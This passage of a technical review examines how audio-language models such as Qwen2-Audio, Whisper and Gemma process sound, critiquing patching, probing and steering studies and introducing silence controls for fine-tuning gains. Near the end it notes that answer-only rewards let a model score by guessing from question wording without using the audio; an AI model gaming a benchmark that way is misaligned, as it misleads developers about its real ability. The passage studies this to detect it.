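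The experiment by Chen and colleagues covers only the text positions, so it doesn't support their suggestion that developers could save computation by treating the early layers of late-fusion models as pure text processors. Those layers also process the audio positions. Xiang and colleagues found that merging audio positions in Qwen2-Audio degraded its transcripts far more at layer 0 than at layer 20, so the layers in between evidently do something with the audio.

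### Which words collect the information

In the position-wise test, Chen and colleagues restored one text position at a time. Restoring the last position recovered the largest share in all five models. They call this position an informational bottleneck, but the test's design guarantees this result in the final layer.

When the prompt listed the possible answers, restoring the middle-layer states at those words had an effect for animals in the Qwen models and for languages in DeSTA and Voxtral. Attention may carry evidence of a bark from the audio to the position of the word "dog", and from there to the last position. This would be an indirect route from sound to answer, like the one Zhang and colleagues found by blocking attention. The route may be different when the prompt doesn't list options.

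Patching can also trace information from the question instead of the sound. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) used a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to give the times of events. The two runs used the same recording but questions about different events. Copying the states of the phrase that named the event in early and middle layers moved the answer towards the right time. Copying the state at the last position helped recover the start time only in the final layers. The event's identity apparently stays in the states of the words that name it until late in the decoder. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found a similarly late effect for tone of voice, with almost no effect at layer 1.

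### Attention heads that respond to audio

Each attention part has several heads, and each head separately selects the positions it takes information from. Qwen2-Audio's decoder has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in total. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) looked for heads that show whether the model is using the recording.

For each head, they measured the share of the last prompt position's attention that goes to the audio positions. If a clip's 250 audio positions receive a combined weight of 0.3, the head's audio share is 30%. They then calculated the correlation ρ between this share and whether the model answered correctly, using a separate set of calibration questions. They called the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, "audio-specialist" heads.

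The name is slightly misleading. A head that always gives 90% of its attention to the audio would not qualify, because that share never varies. A head could qualify if the model gave more wrong answers when the head attended more to the audio.

The heads' audio shares a combine into a listening score:

listening score = Σ ρa / Σ |ρ|

On new questions, the score predicted correct answers better than the same score computed from random heads. It was also higher when replacing the recording with silence changed which option the model chose. The paper doesn't report the size of either effect, so it is hard to judge how useful the score would be for warning users that a model is ignoring the audio. The score may also partly reflect the type of question, if the model is better at some types and attends more to the audio in those.

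### Steering away from silence

Glazer and colleagues also used the heads to choose layers for steering. They ran each question once with the recording and once with silence, and took the difference between the last position's hidden states in every layer that contains a selected head. A layer with more of these heads got more weight. They added the weighted sum s to the final hidden state:

h* = h + βs

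A simplified example, using only the final layer and omitting the rescaling step, shows why this can help. With the recording, "cat" scores 3.0 and "dog" 2.8, so the model answers "cat". With silence, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5. The recording therefore added 0.5 to "cat" and 1.3 to "dog". With β = 1, the method adds these differences again, which gives 3.5 for "cat" and 4.1 for "dog", so the model now answers "dog", which is correct. The method favours answers that the sound made more likely over those the question's text already suggested.

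The table shows percent accuracy on MMAU test-mini. R1-AQA is a Qwen-based model trained further on audio questions with reinforcement learning.

| Intervention | Qwen2-Audio | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 64.5 |
| Steering the outputs of random heads | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| Steering with the best single layer | 53.8 | 65.2 |
| Steering the outputs of the selected heads | 54.3 | 67.8 |
| Steering with the layers that contain the selected heads | 57.3 | 69.4 |

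Qwen2-Audio improved by 14.1 points on speech and by about 5 points each on environmental sound and music. R1-AQA improved by 7.5 points on environmental sound and by 3 to 4 points on speech and music.

The gains are large enough to be convincing, but they don't show that the selected heads are special. In Qwen2-Audio, those heads are all in layers 14 to 26. Random heads come from all 32 layers, including early ones where, according to Chen and colleagues, the text positions hold little information about the audio. When Glazer and colleagues used random heads to choose layers, accuracy rose by only about two points in each model, perhaps because some of the weight went to these early layers. Giving layers 14 to 26 equal weight would be a better control.

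*Steering Where to Listen* (2026) steered the model using the contrast between differently worded instructions for the same recording. This changed which moments in the recording the model attended to, while steering based on modality did not.

### Repetition loops in Whisper

Some failures are easier to trace in a speech recogniser because the correct output is known. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studied Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. Unlike Qwen2-Audio, Whisper has its own text decoder, with separate cross-attention modules that take information from the encoder's output.

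Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. If someone says "hey" ten times, it may write the word hundreds of times. The researchers collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to cause such loops. They then changed one decoder component at a time, either setting its output to zero or replacing it with that component's output for a clean recording.

Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing only head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. This suggests that loops start when the decoder loses its place in the recording. But a transcript can stop repeating and still be wrong, so these figures don't show how often the transcript was corrected.

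### Predicting invented transcripts

Glazer and colleagues' evidence on hallucination, meaning transcripts that don't match the recording, comes from linear probes trained at the end of each transcript to separate error-free transcripts from those with the most errors. On the audiobook recordings of LibriSpeech, the best probe was 93.4% accurate for Whisper and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, accuracy was 88.1% for Whisper and 83.6% for Qwen2-Audio. A high error rate can also come from misheard words, so the probes detect bad transcripts in general, including invented ones.

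Another probe distinguished speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy in layers 10 to 28 of Whisper's decoder, even though Whisper had transcribed the other sounds as coherent words. The researchers conclude that the decoder represents the difference but still produces confident transcripts. However, the speech and the other sounds came from different collections, and the decoder had already written a transcript when the probe read its state. If Whisper tends to invent the same few phrases, the probe could have detected those phrases rather than the absence of speech.

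### Expected words instead of spoken ones

To study context bias, Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences that contain an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then replaced all or part of individual components' output with what the same components produce for white noise.

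Altering hidden states corrected 136 of Whisper's 153 errors and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Altering only those in the encoder corrected 130 and 171, respectively. The researchers conclude that the encoder already represents which words fit the context, and that noise disrupts this representation.

That is plausible, since the encoder mixes information across the whole sentence. But the search covered patches throughout both networks. When "rice" and "lice" have similar scores, many small disturbances could change which word is chosen, and a search through many components would probably find one that corrects the error. It would be useful to know how often the same search turns a correct "lice" into "rice". Changes to the decoder also corrected 126 of Whisper's errors, so most of them had no single location.

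### A clinical description that makes transcription worse

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder that can result from conditions such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. Giving a model a description of the speaker's diagnosis and symptoms often makes its transcription of dysarthric speech worse, even though the description could in principle help. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports this result across ten models and 11,218 recordings.

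Further controls used Google's small model Gemma-4-E2B, whose word error rate rose from 30.2% with audio alone to 37.2% when a full clinical profile was added. Replacing the correct profile with another speaker's did not lower the error rate. Unrelated text of the same length raised it almost as much as the profile did, while extra transcription instructions of that length did the least damage. The clinical content therefore seems to matter less than the presence of text that isn't an instruction. Fine-tuning with LoRA eliminated the damage.

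*Mechanistic Insights into Audio-Language Models for Impaired Speech*, an ICML 2026 paper, traces how a clinical prompt worsens transcription inside Gemma-4-E2B. It compares an audio-only run with a clinical-prompt run that uses the same recording and differs only in the prompt. The patch copies the hidden state at the last input position in a middle layer from the audio-only run into the clinical-prompt run. Replacing this one state closed 57–60% of the gap in word error rate. If the gap was the seven points that Moure and colleagues measured, the patch removed about four.

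This one state, computed before the model writes a word, affects the whole transcript because it influences the first word and later positions can attend to it. For example, it may determine whether the model starts to transcribe or to comment on the speaker. The remaining errors could arise because later positions still attend directly to the clinical description.

The study also tested whether the parts of the hidden state that identify the prompt are the ones that cause the errors. About 27 of the numbers in the hidden state were enough to identify the prompt with 99.8% accuracy, but patching only these closed 1–10% of the gap, while patching the other 1,516 closed 40–59%. A probe can therefore identify the prompt almost perfectly from numbers that contribute little to the errors.

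The 27 numbers are still important for their size, closing an average of 0.04 to 0.37% of the gap per number, compared with 0.03 to 0.04% for the others. Patching random groups of 27 would be a fairer comparison. The main conclusion still holds because most of the repair comes from the rest of the state.

Patching requires a second run without the clinical description. To avoid this, the researchers trained a linear correction that estimates the shift caused by the prompt and reverses it in a single run. The correction can move the hidden state along at most 128 directions. It closed 60% of the gap, as much as patching did, and transcription of difficult recordings was slightly better than with audio alone. The clinical description may provide some useful information once the correction removes most of the damage, though the correction itself could also have improved transcription on those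 recordings.

### What to use instead of the recording

Silence preserves the number of audio positions, which makes patching simple. Chen and colleagues also defend it as a neutral baseline that removes the acoustic information without introducing artefacts. But silence is as unusual an input here as in the benchmark controls, and Whisper tends to output words for non-speech audio, which shows that a model may not process the absence of speech as an absence of information.

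Silence also differs from a barking recording in too many ways to show which information the answer depends on. A restored state could raise the probability of "dog" by giving later layers the information that the recording contains a dog, that it contains some animal, or only that it isn't silent. If the corrupted run used a cat's meow in the same scene at the same volume, most of these differences would disappear, and the patch would have to restore information that distinguishes a dog from a cat.

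For text models, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting the input by replacing words with comparable ones. It found that the choice of corruption method can change the conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some methods make a model behave abnormally. Audio researchers could follow this advice by mixing different animal sounds into the same background recording.

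Researchers can also keep the recording and change only the text, as in the study of Gemma-4-E2B. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models recordings with false descriptions, such as a continuous alarm with the text "The sound is not constant". They used only cases that the models answered correctly without the description. They then copied hidden states from a run without the description into the run with it. Copying the state at the answer position restored the answer that fits the audio in 81% of cases on average, ranging from 50% for emotion to 98% for yes-or-no questions about sounds.

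Copying the states at the audio positions had no effect, and Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that perception is not the problem. But the recording comes before the description in their prompts, so the hidden states at the audio positions are the same in both runs and copying them cannot change anything. Copying the states at the question's positions also had no effect. This result is more informative because the question comes after the description, so its states could have carried the description's influence.

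### Unnatural states and backup routes

A patched run combines states that never occur together in an ordinary run. One position contains information about a dog, while the audio positions still represent silence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such interventions often produce states outside a network's normal range. These states can activate circuits that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, so a patch may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

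A decoder that receives an unfamiliar input can produce a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the recording. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer and colleagues skipped the upper encoder layers of Qwen2-Audio and passed the output of earlier layers directly to the decoder. In 390 of 400 recordings, the model wrote "Kids are talking by the door" for at least one layer, whatever the speaker had said. The researchers think the sentence comes from a collection of emotional speech in the training data.

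Researchers disagree about how often this misleads them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a hidden state can work through a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is. The paper also cites evidence that distortions grow with the distance between the original and patched states. This is another reason to compare similar recordings with each other rather than with silence, whose hidden states are probably far from those of all the recordings.

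Removing information, by contrast, can miss a real cause. If one component stops working, another may already carry the same information, or later layers may compensate (self-repair). In Whisper, changing a single self-attention or feed-forward part had no measurable effect on repetition loops, but several of these parts together might still sustain a loop. Changing them in groups would be a stronger test.

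### One prompt, one language

Most of these experiments use a single prompt format, and small changes to the format can affect the results. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave models spoken and written sentences that contradicted each other. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, but in 47–50% when the audio came last. Ultravox favoured the text in both orders.

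Cho and colleagues identified the heads and neurons that mattered most for using the audio, and those that mattered most for using the text. When they removed the text group's contribution at the text positions, Qwen2-Audio's rate of following the audio rose from 33% to 82% on sentences that differed in an adjective. When they removed the audio group's contribution instead, the rate fell to 13%. They conclude that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. But the same result would follow if each source only raised the score of its own answer and the text usually added more. Removing the text's contribution would then leave the audio's answer with the higher score, even if the text had never suppressed it.

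They also copied the hidden states at the audio positions from late layers into earlier ones, which raised the average rate of following the audio from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. They treat 50% as balanced, but choosing randomly between the two options would also give 50%, so the gain is meaningful only if the patched model still answers correctly when the text and audio agree. The best layers for this patch varied with the language and the structure of the prompt, so the best layer for one English prompt may not be the best for another.

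Modica, Landin and Farahani (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced how the speech model SpiritLM recalls facts. Their initial results suggest that the mechanisms the model uses for text carry over only partly to speech, so it may recall the same fact differently when a question is spoken.

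## Information the model holds but does not use in its answer

On SonicBench, a probe on Qwen2-Audio's encoder distinguished high pitch from low 96% of the time, but the model's answers on the same task were right only 52% of the time. The difference between these accuracies, here 44 points, is the probe-answer gap. Studies of where such gaps arise seem to conflict. One found that information about sounds is still present in the decoder's last layer, and another found that information about speaking style degrades on the way there.

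### Five encoders and one language model

Jo and colleagues built five small audio-language models around the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Two use Whisper encoders (Tiny and Small), and three use encoders from codecs (EnCodec, DAC-VAE and WavTokenizer). They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. Speech recognition made up 65% of the training examples, captions of environmental sound 25% and emotion recognition 10%.

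The codec versions did worse than the Whisper versions on emotion and captions, whereas they should have done better if training on transcripts had made Whisper discard too much information. Whisper-Tiny and EnCodec's encoder are about the same size, but the Whisper-Tiny model had an F1 score of 0.444 on emotion and the EnCodec model 0.393. On a measure of how well captions match reference captions, the Whisper-Tiny model scored 0.685 and the EnCodec model 0.259.

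Swapping in a codec therefore doesn't fix the problem, at least with this projector. Codec vectors may be harder for a small projector to translate, so the result doesn't show that Whisper keeps everything. The comparison also leaves out self-supervised encoders such as WavLM, which are more obvious candidates for recognising emotion.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the five models. The probes read the encoder's output, and the answers are the full model's choices among lettered options.

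| Material | Guessing | Whisper-Tiny, encoder probe | Whisper-Tiny, answers | EnCodec, encoder probe | EnCodec, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech (IEMOCAP) | 25 | 65 | 53 | 56 | 52 |
| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | 10 | 100 | 88 | 85 | 17 |
| Coughs, laughter and similar (VocalSound) | 17 | 83 | 41 | 55 | 27 |
| Environmental sound (ESC-10) | 10 | 93 | 37 | 76 | 44 |
| Recordings of city places (TAU) | 10 | 58 | 8 | 59 | 11 |
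| Music genre (GTZAN) | 10 | 82 | 9 | 66 | 11 |
| Musical instrument (NSynth) | 11 | 90 | 8 | 61 | 17 |

In the Whisper-Tiny model, the gap is smallest for emotion and digits, which are close to what the projector's training covered. It is largest for music, where the answers are no better than guesses. For emotion, the gap is 12 points on IEMOCAP, which was partly in the training data, and 25 points on CREMA-D, which was not. The IEMOCAP answers may also benefit from overlap between the training and test recordings, since the paper lists 2,000 test recordings but the session held out of training has only 1,241.

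Jo and colleagues treat a probe's accuracy as an upper bound on the model's accuracy, but their results contradict this. With WavTokenizer, the encoder probe recognised 25% of spoken commands, while the model answered 47% correctly. On ESC-10, the EnCodec model gave more correct answers than the Whisper-Tiny model, although the probe on EnCodec's encoder did worse than the probe on Whisper-Tiny's.

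Probes on the decoder's last layer test whether the information is still present after the projector and the decoder. For the Whisper-Tiny model, the probes scored 72.5% on genres and 67.7% on instruments, while the answers scored 8.5% and 5.6%. On IEMOCAP, the answers scored higher than the probe, at 79.5% compared with 56.5%. These figures seem to come from only about 200 recordings per task, which may be why the IEMOCAP answers are so far above the 53% in the table.

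### Retraining only the answer letters

If the last hidden state distinguishes a guitar from a flute, the output head may be failing to turn that difference into the right letter. To test this, Jo and colleagues saved the last layer's hidden state at the position just before the answer, then retrained only the output head's rows for the answer letters. This changes about 10,000 weights for a question with four options and 26,000 for one with ten. Average accuracy over six tasks rose by 30–42 points, depending on the encoder. The researchers call this causal evidence that the failure lies in the readout, the step from the last hidden state to a word.

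That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the retrained rows are themselves a linear probe. They differ from an ordinary probe only in starting from the model's own values and lacking the constant that a probe adds to each class's score, and their results are nearly the same. The table gives percent accuracy for Whisper-Small, with all the probes on the decoder's last layer.

| Task | Original answers | Constant added to each letter's score | Retrained letter rows | Last-layer probe |
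|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 57.9 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| Spoken digits | 74.5 | 79.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Coughs, laughter and similar | 54.0 | 54.0 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 35.2 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Musical instrument | 14.7 | 16.7 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Music genre | 13.7 | 14.0 | 74.9 | 79.6 |

The same thing happened with a second language model, Ministral 3. With Whisper-Small, the retrained rows averaged 79.6% and the probes 80.1%.

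If a linear probe succeeds at this position, retraining the rows is almost certain to succeed too. It would probably also succeed for properties unrelated to the question. If the researchers had labelled the music clips by loudness, with A for the loudest, the retrained model would answer "A" to loud clips even when asked about the genre. The experiment shows that the information is available at the position that produces the answer, but not that the decoder had identified the genre and then output the wrong letter.

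In the control experiments, restricting the model to answer letters changed accuracy by only 0.23 points on average, because it already chose a letter in 98.5% of cases. Adding a constant to each letter's score helped little, so a fixed preference for certain letters isn't the main problem. Replacing the letters with class names raised accuracy on spoken digits from 74.5% to 99.0%, so the letters caused much of the error on that task. With class names, accuracy was still only 12.1% on instruments and 17.1% on genres.

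A stricter test would retrain the rows with the options in one order and then evaluate them with the options in a different order. A row that had only learned to detect jazz would fail, because jazz would now have a different letter. If accuracy stayed high, the decoder must already have selected the right option. Jo and colleagues shuffled the options and accuracy was again about 76%, but they seem to have retrained the rows for each new order.

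### Questions, statements and emotions

Tone of voice allows a cleaner test because speakers can say the same words in different ways. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged used sentences such as "He is on the lilo", spoken as a statement or a question, and sentences that actors read in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2.5 and Phi-4-Multimodal.

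They first probed the projector's output, averaged over time, and tested the probes on new speakers. They also ran the same probes on an encoder with random weights. In the three models with Whisper-style encoders, the probes identified emotions with 69–92% accuracy, 28–35 points higher than with random weights. They distinguished questions from statements with 71–81% accuracy, 19–26 points higher than with random weights.

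Phi-4 did as well on questions, but its result for emotion on CREMA-D was 54%, six points worse than with random weights. The researchers classify this as a failure of perception, but probes on a late decoder layer could still extract 0.93 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions. That information must have come through the projector, which had made it harder to read.

Peng and Nuchged applied the logit lens inside the decoder at the answer position. They measured AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen question got a higher score for "question", relative to "statement", than a randomly chosen statement did. AUC is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the scores separate the two classes perfectly. For emotion, they averaged the AUCs for the four classes. AUC at the best layer was between 0.81 and 1.00 in eight of the eleven combinations of model and dataset.

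To measure how much of this reached the answers, they also gave each model the transcript alone, and the transcript with a written cue such as "(with anger)". The recovered share compares the three results:

recovered share = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

On another emotion dataset, Audio Flamingo 3 identified 20.7% of emotions from the transcript, 68.0% from the recording and 99.1% with the cue. The recording improved on the transcript by 47.3 points and the cue by 78.4, so the recovered share is 47.3/78.4, or 60%. The table gives the shares for the main datasets in percent. DeSTA2.5 has no figure for CREMA-D because its training data included that dataset.

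| Dataset | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4 | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement (IViE) | 36 | 31 | 30 | 0 |
| Emotion (CREMA-D) | 48 | 23 | 92 | – |
| Emotion (VESUS) | 24 | 16 | 43 | 59 |

In seven of the eleven combinations, the researchers conclude that the model represents the tone but underuses it. The written cue is a very high standard for comparison, though, because a model given the words "with anger" only has to repeat the emotion. On VESUS, Audio Flamingo 3 identified 57% of emotions from the recordings, and the probe on its projector identified 69%. The model was 12 points below the probe, a much smaller gap than the recovered share of 43% suggests.

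AUC also does not depend on the cutoff a model uses to choose between two answers. If every question scores higher than every statement, but all the scores still favour "statement", AUC is 1 and the model never answers "question". DeSTA2.5 behaved much like this. Its hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" to every recording. Such a model may only need a different cutoff.

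### Pushing the answer towards the right tone

Peng and Nuchged then steered the models by adding a vector at the answer position, in the layer where the logit lens worked best. The vector was the difference between the average states for two classes, added at strength α. This moved the answer in the expected direction in all 18 combinations they tested. Each unit of α raised the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, by 0.29 to 3.20. For Qwen2.5-Omni on questions and statements, the rise was 1.34, which multiplies the odds of "question" over "statement" by about 3.8.

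Activation patching, which copies in the late hidden state from a recording of the opposite class, also worked in every case. It changed the log-odds by about 0.5 in Phi-4 on VESUS, by 3.2–3.4 in Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, and by 8 or more in most of Audio Flamingo 3's tests on CREMA-D. These experiments show that the late hidden state affects the answer.

Steering results are weaker evidence that the edit recovers knowledge the model wasn't using. With α = 2, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised every angry recording in a test with neutral and angry voices, up from 37%. But the edit adds the same vector to every recording, so it provides no information about which ones are angry, and a model that always answered "angry" would get the same score. The researchers acknowledge that some neutral recordings also changed to "angry", and describe the effect as a directional bias. Accuracy on both classes at each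 value of α would show whether a moderate edit corrects a bad cutoff or only replaces missed angry recordings with neutral ones labelled "angry". The same caution applies to their test with sparse features, where changing 33–102 features shifted the answer to the chosen class in 17 of the 18 combinations.

Averaged over matched pairs, patching moves the hidden state by about d, so its effect should be close to that of adding d once if the later layers respond roughly in proportion. For Qwen2.5-Omni on questions, the effects are similar, at 1.15 for patching and 1.34 for adding d. For DeSTA2.5, they are 7.15 and 0.29, a gap that remains puzzling.

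### Seven speaking styles

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tracks speaking style through Whisper, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma, a model that replies in a cloned voice. The researchers used the Expresso recordings, in which four speakers say the same sentences in different styles. They studied seven styles, including happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispering. The probes took an average over the audio positions as input, and the researchers tested them on a speaker left out of training. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three models that answer questions; chance is 14%.

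| Model | Best encoder layer, probe | Last decoder layer, probe | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82 | 79 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85 | 74 | 54 |
| Chroma | 85 | 60 | 23 |

The paper's abstract describes style information as "consistently degraded before reaching the output", but in Qwen2-Audio the drop is only three points. The styles are easier to distinguish from Qwen2-Audio's last layer than from Qwen2.5-Omni's, yet Qwen2.5-Omni names the right style more than twice as often. Evidently, a model doesn't use more style information just because more of it is readable at the last layer.

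Chroma shows a real drop in probe accuracy, but not a steady one. Accuracy fell to 57% at the start of one of its later networks, rose to 80% twelve layers later, and ended at 60%. The researchers suggest that the network partly reconstructs the style from context, but the words can't supply it because the speakers say the same sentences in every style. Either the information was there all along and averaging hid it, or the sound reached those layers by another route. Probes with a hidden layer did no better, but they used the same averages, so they don't rule out the first explanation.

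The answers may also understate what the models could detect from the voice. The prompt asked what the person was saying and for a brief description of the tone. A program then matched the reply against lists of keywords and took the first match. If it searched the whole reply, a model that quoted "Happy reading!" and called the tone sad would count as answering "happy". This could explain why the only sentences that got the same tone from every model in every style contained words like "happy". The researchers see that pattern as support for their method. Qwen2.5-Omni also described sad speech as "sleepy", which was counted as wrong even though the model had apparently detected the slow, quiet delivery.

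To find out whether the words or the voice determined the answers, Koduru and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI). It is 0 when one variable reveals nothing about another and 1 when each determines the other. Their leakage ratio is

NMI(named tone, sentence) / [NMI(named tone, sentence) + NMI(named tone, style)]

For Qwen2-Audio, this ratio was 0.2335/(0.2335 + 0.0056), or 0.98, so its answers depended almost entirely on the words. The ratio was 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure favours words because there are far more sentences than styles. Sorting the sentences into seven groups lowered the ratios to 0.79 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.32 for Chroma and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The two Qwen models still differed sharply, but Chroma went from depending mostly on words to depending mostly on style.

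In a final experiment, they retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to make style easier to read and the sentence's content harder. A classifier on the projector's output then identified the style with 93% accuracy, but the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 19.7% to 18.0%. The decoder stayed frozen and the training didn't involve generating text, so the model wasn't trained to use the clearer signal in its answers.

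### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Jo and colleagues | *Represented but Ignored* | Koduru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Sounds, music, digits, emotion | Question or statement, emotion | Speaking style |
| Late hidden states | Answer position, in the letter test | Answer position | Average over audio positions |
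| Training of the models | New projector, frozen language model | Released models | Released models |
| Late-layer result | 60–100% accuracy with Whisper-Small | AUC of 0.81–1.00 in 8 of 11 cases | 60–79% accuracy |

Part of the conflict is in how the papers describe their results. Jo and colleagues emphasise the information that remains, while Koduru and colleagues emphasise what is lost. With Whisper-Small, probe accuracy on city sounds was 90% at the encoder and 83% at the last layer, although the two tests used different samples. That decline is larger than the one for speaking style in Qwen2-Audio.

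Whether information fades in later layers can also depend on the property, even within a single model. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) probed Qwen2.5-Omni and Google's Gemma-4 12B, which has no separate encoder. In Gemma, the accuracy of probes for gender, accent, emotion and pitch fell between layers 10 and 25. Probes at the last layer still identified which word a speaker had prolonged with 96.2% accuracy, but the model answered that question correctly only 37.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy can therefore appear whether or not the information fades.

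Peng and colleagues avoided a problem with averaging that affected SonicBench's comparison questions by joining two utterances and giving the probe a separate average for each. Using Gemma's fourth layer, the probe identified the higher-pitched utterance with 97.9% accuracy, while the model's answers were at chance.

An average over audio positions can't show whether information reached the position that produces the answer. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, compared calm and frustrated recordings of the same requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes picked out the frustrated recording of a pair 67% of the time in the encoder and 61% at the answer position. In MiMo-Audio, the figures were 69% and 54%, and 54% is no better than chance. *VocalGrad* (2026) also probes both audio positions and the answer position.

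Position doesn't explain every decline in probe accuracy. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026), probes for emotion in the voice became less accurate with depth for both averaged states and the last position's state. But Zhang and colleagues could still identify sounds and music genres from later-layer states at the prompt's text positions, even when the model answered wrongly. Their best probes scored 75–82% on environmental sound and 67–90% on genres across three models.

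Training may contribute as well. The language model that Jo and colleagues used had no audio training, so it had never learned to discard details of a sound that don't help with transcription. Released models may have learned to do so. Comparing these three studies can't test this, because their models differ in too many other ways.

### Five explanations for a gap

Suppose a probe detects a dog in a recording, but the model answers "cat". At least five explanations are possible:

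- **Lost information.** The encoder's output distinguishes the bark, but later hidden states don't.
- **Unused information.** The decoder's states still distinguish the bark, but the answer doesn't depend on that difference. This may be what happened when models captioned a video without mentioning the typing in its soundtrack.
- **Faulty mapping.** The decoder has settled on the dog, but the output head favours the wrong letter or word.
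- **Misunderstood question.** The model doesn't know what the question is asking, or what the benchmark counts as "high" pitch.
- **Over-strong probe.** The probe detects something that accompanies dogs, or learned the task from its labels.

A different experiment separates each pair.

| Explanations | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Lost or unused | Freeze the layers up to a chosen point and train the later ones. If the sound then improves answers about new recordings, the information had survived to that point. |
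| Lost or faulty mapping | Probe the answer position. A mapping can be at fault only if the information got there. |
| Lost or misunderstood | Define the terms and include example recordings in the prompt. Better answers mean that the information wasn't lost. |
| Lost or over-strong probe | Repeat the early probe with an untrained encoder and new recordings. If it no longer has an advantage, there may have been nothing to lose. |
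| Unused or faulty mapping | Retrain the letter rows with one order of options and test with another. Success means that the decoder had chosen an option. |
| Unused or misunderstood | Replace the recording with the words "a dog barks". A correct answer means that the model understood the question. |
| Unused or over-strong probe | Test the probe on barks indoors and on parks without dogs. If it fails, it had detected something else. |
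| Faulty mapping or misunderstood | Change the answer format but keep the question, then reword the question but keep the format. The change that helps identifies the fault. |
| Faulty mapping or over-strong probe | Retrain the letter rows on hidden states from an unrelated question. If they do equally well, the labels taught them the task. |
| Misunderstood or over-strong probe | Put the probe's labelled examples in the model's prompt. If the gap closes, the model had lacked the criterion. |

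*Represented but Ignored* includes a version of the test with a written description. Given that description, Qwen2.5-Omni identified 98% of the emotions in VESUS and DeSTA2.5 identified 91%, so both models understood the question. Jo and colleagues report no such test for music. Their models may have failed to connect the sound of a guitar with the word "guitar", or may not have treated the prompt as a question about instruments.

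The models' failure to detect frustrated voices is the closest to being fully explained. Luo and colleagues asked eight models to label the tone as neutral or frustrated. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Seven of the eight detected acted anger in 73–100% of recordings when asked the same kind of question, so neither the question nor the answer words can be the main problem for those seven. Human listeners labelled only 65.3% of the calm and frustrated excerpts correctly, so the cue was faint. In the open model whose probe was at chance at the answer position, this faint information most likely never reached that position.

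## What fine-tuning gains consist of, tested with silence

Fine-tuning can raise an audio-language model's benchmark score by more than ten points. A model can improve without using the recording, by learning which answers tend to be correct or how to word its choice, though developers often credit better audio understanding. Running the silence control before and after fine-tuning helps separate these causes.

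### How the training methods work

Suppose a training question asks which animal is in a recording, and the correct option is "dog". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to answer "dog". In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model answers each question several times and is then trained on its own correct answers. If it never answers "dog", it learns nothing from that question.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, also learns from wrong replies. The model generates a group of replies to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage compares each reply with its group:

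Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the correct reply more probable and the others less probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. If the replies in the group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero. A variant called VCRL therefore favours questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

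The reward depends only on the answer, so a model that guesses "dog" from the wording of the question gets the same reward as one that uses the bark in the audio.

### Audio gain and silence gain

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, compared these four methods on Qwen2-Audio and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They trained each model for 200 steps with LoRA on 10,446 multiple-choice questions about environmental sound, musical instruments and conversations. They then measured two changes:

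audio gain = accuracy with recordings after training − accuracy with recordings before

silence gain = accuracy with silence after training − accuracy with silence before

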